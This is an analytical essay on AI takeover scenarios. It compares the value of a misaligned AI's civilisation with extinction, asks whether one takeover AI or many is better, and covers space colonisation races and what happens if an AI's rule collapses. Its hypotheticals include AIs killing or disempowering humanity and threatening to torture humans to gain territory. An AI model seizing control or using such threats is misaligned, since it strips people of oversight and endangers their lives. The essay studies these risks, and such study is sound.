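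A worthless AI civilisation could be worse than an empty universe because, as MacAskill notes, it would plausibly keep aliens out. Suppose that after an ordinary extinction there is a 75 per cent chance that a civilisation as good as ours replaces us. That extinction loses a quarter of the expected value of our future. A takeover by an AI whose civilisation is worth nothing loses all of it, which is four times as bad. The takeover would be no worse than the extinction only if the AI's civilisation were worth at least three-quarters as much as ours.

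These comparisons leave out the people alive when the AI takes over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say a takeover would plausibly be an ethical catastrophe if it killed everyone or deprived people of the capacity to lead flourishing lives. We can agree without knowing whether the AI's civilisation would be better than ours a million years from now.

### Could the AI's own future be valuable?

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see flourish. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. He guessed that good successors could recover 25 per cent of the expected value we would lose by building unaligned AI. He was very uncertain about this figure and thought further work could reduce it to zero or raise it above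 90 per cent.

One of Christiano's examples, which he called implausible, was to simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand over control. Nobody would have designed them to serve us, but evolution might have given them love and curiosity. Christiano didn't expect AIs to turn out like this by default. He argued that comparing AIs to companies was as accurate as comparing them to children, and imagined an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe to maximise its profits.

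*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues more optimistically that even paperclip makers could be conscious and enjoy their work. Consciousness may not be rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses. AIs trained largely on human writing would also pick up human ideas about what is valuable, so their goals might be less alien than making paperclips. And humans with aligned AIs would probably spend most of their wealth on themselves instead of filling the universe with happy minds. In either future, the number of conscious AIs would depend mainly on whether they were efficient workers.

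A commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* takes the opposite view, that most singletons would leave a universe of almost entirely dead matter. Even if the AI were conscious, it would have wasted nearly all the resources that could have supported good lives. Christiano's essay gives a reason to expect this, which is that if we don't value what an AI is trying to achieve, we shouldn't count on it to produce much of value by accident.

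The number of conscious minds the AI would need depends on its goal. An AI that made paperclips would need workers only until it ran out of metal, and the paperclips wouldn't be conscious. An AI whose goal was to keep making discoveries might need thinking minds for as long as its energy lasted. If those minds were conscious and enjoyed their work, that future could be worth a great deal.

The EA Forum reply also underestimates what a minority could do in a human future. If people who wanted to create happy minds owned 1 per cent of the resources in Bostrom's estimate, they could create 10^56 lives. They would need a society that let them use their share as they liked, which a human dictator might not allow. Under a lone AI, nobody would have a share unless the AI chose to give them one.

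### One misaligned power or many

Stopping one misaligned AI from taking over might only leave several others in control. Whether that would be better depends partly on how often they would fight. An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this picture of conflict "largely flawed and unpersuasive", though it agrees that the risk of suffering deserves attention.

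MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to cross light years of space in view of the defender, who could keep moving the targets. The defender could also surround its system with dust, since hitting even a grain at close to the speed of light would cause a powerful explosion. If he is right, the most dangerous time would be before the AIs spread out, while they still shared the Earth with us.

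Several AIs could also threaten one another, which a lone AI could not do. For example, if one AI cared about humans, another might threaten to torture humans unless it was given more territory.

Competition could also put an AI that is kind to humans at a disadvantage. Suppose one AI reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a tenth of its gains on keeping humans comfortable and grows by 9 per cent. If they start out equal, the first will be about six times as large after 200 years, and it may then be able to destroy the second. A lone AI could care for humans without this risk. The risk would also be smaller if territory were easy to defend, since the larger AI might be unable to use its advantage.

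Unclaimed stars would still go to whoever arrived first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models the race for them. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up their resources and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, that colonists have different values or can change them, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

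If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey on average, it founds *N*/*A* new colonies. At the front of the race, this number settles at one. If it were higher, some colonists could leave earlier or fly faster, lose more seeds and still pull ahead. Others would have to do the same to keep up, until the losses cancelled out all the growth. For example, a colony at the front might launch a million seeds and found only one new colony.

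Colonists would also devote many resources to making their seeds tougher. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, one in a million survives when the seeds can penetrate twice as far, and one in a thousand when they can penetrate four times as far.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind would hurry after the front instead of building a lasting civilisation. He acknowledges that slower colonists with different values might follow and use what was left, a possibility his model largely ignores. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that what our descendants do at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

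A lone AI could avoid this race by colonising at whatever speed wasted the fewest resources. That would be good only if it used the resources well. An AI that made paperclips would use the saved resources to make more paperclips, and if its workers suffered, this could increase the total amount of suffering.

Several AIs might also be less of an all-or-nothing gamble than one. Suppose that any misaligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of having goals that would produce a good future. A lone AI would then have a 10 per cent chance of using the whole universe well. If ten AIs had independent goals and shared the universe equally, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one used its tenth well. The expected share used well is 10 per cent in both cases, but it would fall to 5 per cent for the ten AIs if a race between them used up half the resources. A lone AI is therefore better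 if we want the largest expected amount of good, although several are better if we mainly want something good to exist somewhere. However, AIs trained in similar ways might have similar flaws, in which case having ten would help much less.

If humans survived, they would have a better chance of correcting their mistake in a world of many AIs than under a singleton. Thompson finds that if people can take some of their production to a rival AI, a patient AI will take less from them. Humans might also learn from one misaligned AI and build a better one while the others kept the first in check. But these advantages would disappear if the AIs no longer needed humans or agreed to merge. Defences strong enough to prevent war would also protect a cruel AI from intervention, and MacAskill notes that the original division of the stars might then last indefinitely.

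A world with many misaligned AIs is therefore safer for humans than a world with one mainly while the AIs still need humans. After that, a single AI that cared about humans even slightly might be safer.

### If its rule failed after a thousand years

If the lone AI ruled for a thousand years and then broke up or lost its goals, ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have gone no further than 100 light years. That region contains roughly 15,000 stars, or about one ten-millionth of the galaxy. The delay would make little difference, because the expansion of the universe puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year. Nearly all of Bostrom's 10^58 lives would still be possible.

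But the AI might have sent out much faster ships early on. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy. Each could carry an AI and the machines to build an industry. If the AI on Earth later changed its goals and ordered the AIs on the spacecraft to stop, they would have no reason to obey. What the AI did in its first few decades in power could then determine most of the long-run future, even if its rule on Earth lasted only a thousand years.

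If the AI broke up into factions before it sent out such ships, the world would become multipolar and the race for space could begin. Surviving humans might find allies among the factions or die in a war between them. If the AI had been protecting them, its collapse could be disastrous for them.

A change in the AI's goals would be another gamble. An AI that only made paperclips would already be producing almost nothing of value, but it could start to cause suffering, and an AI that had been kind to humans could stop caring about them. There would be more reason for hope if reflection tended to lead AIs towards better values, but nobody knows whether it does.

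The lone AI could also stop working. Human survivors could then rebuild, and a delay of a thousand years would matter little to the long-run future. If the AI had killed everyone, another species might eventually build a civilisation, but humans would be gone permanently unless somebody had stored the information needed to recreate them and wanted to use it.
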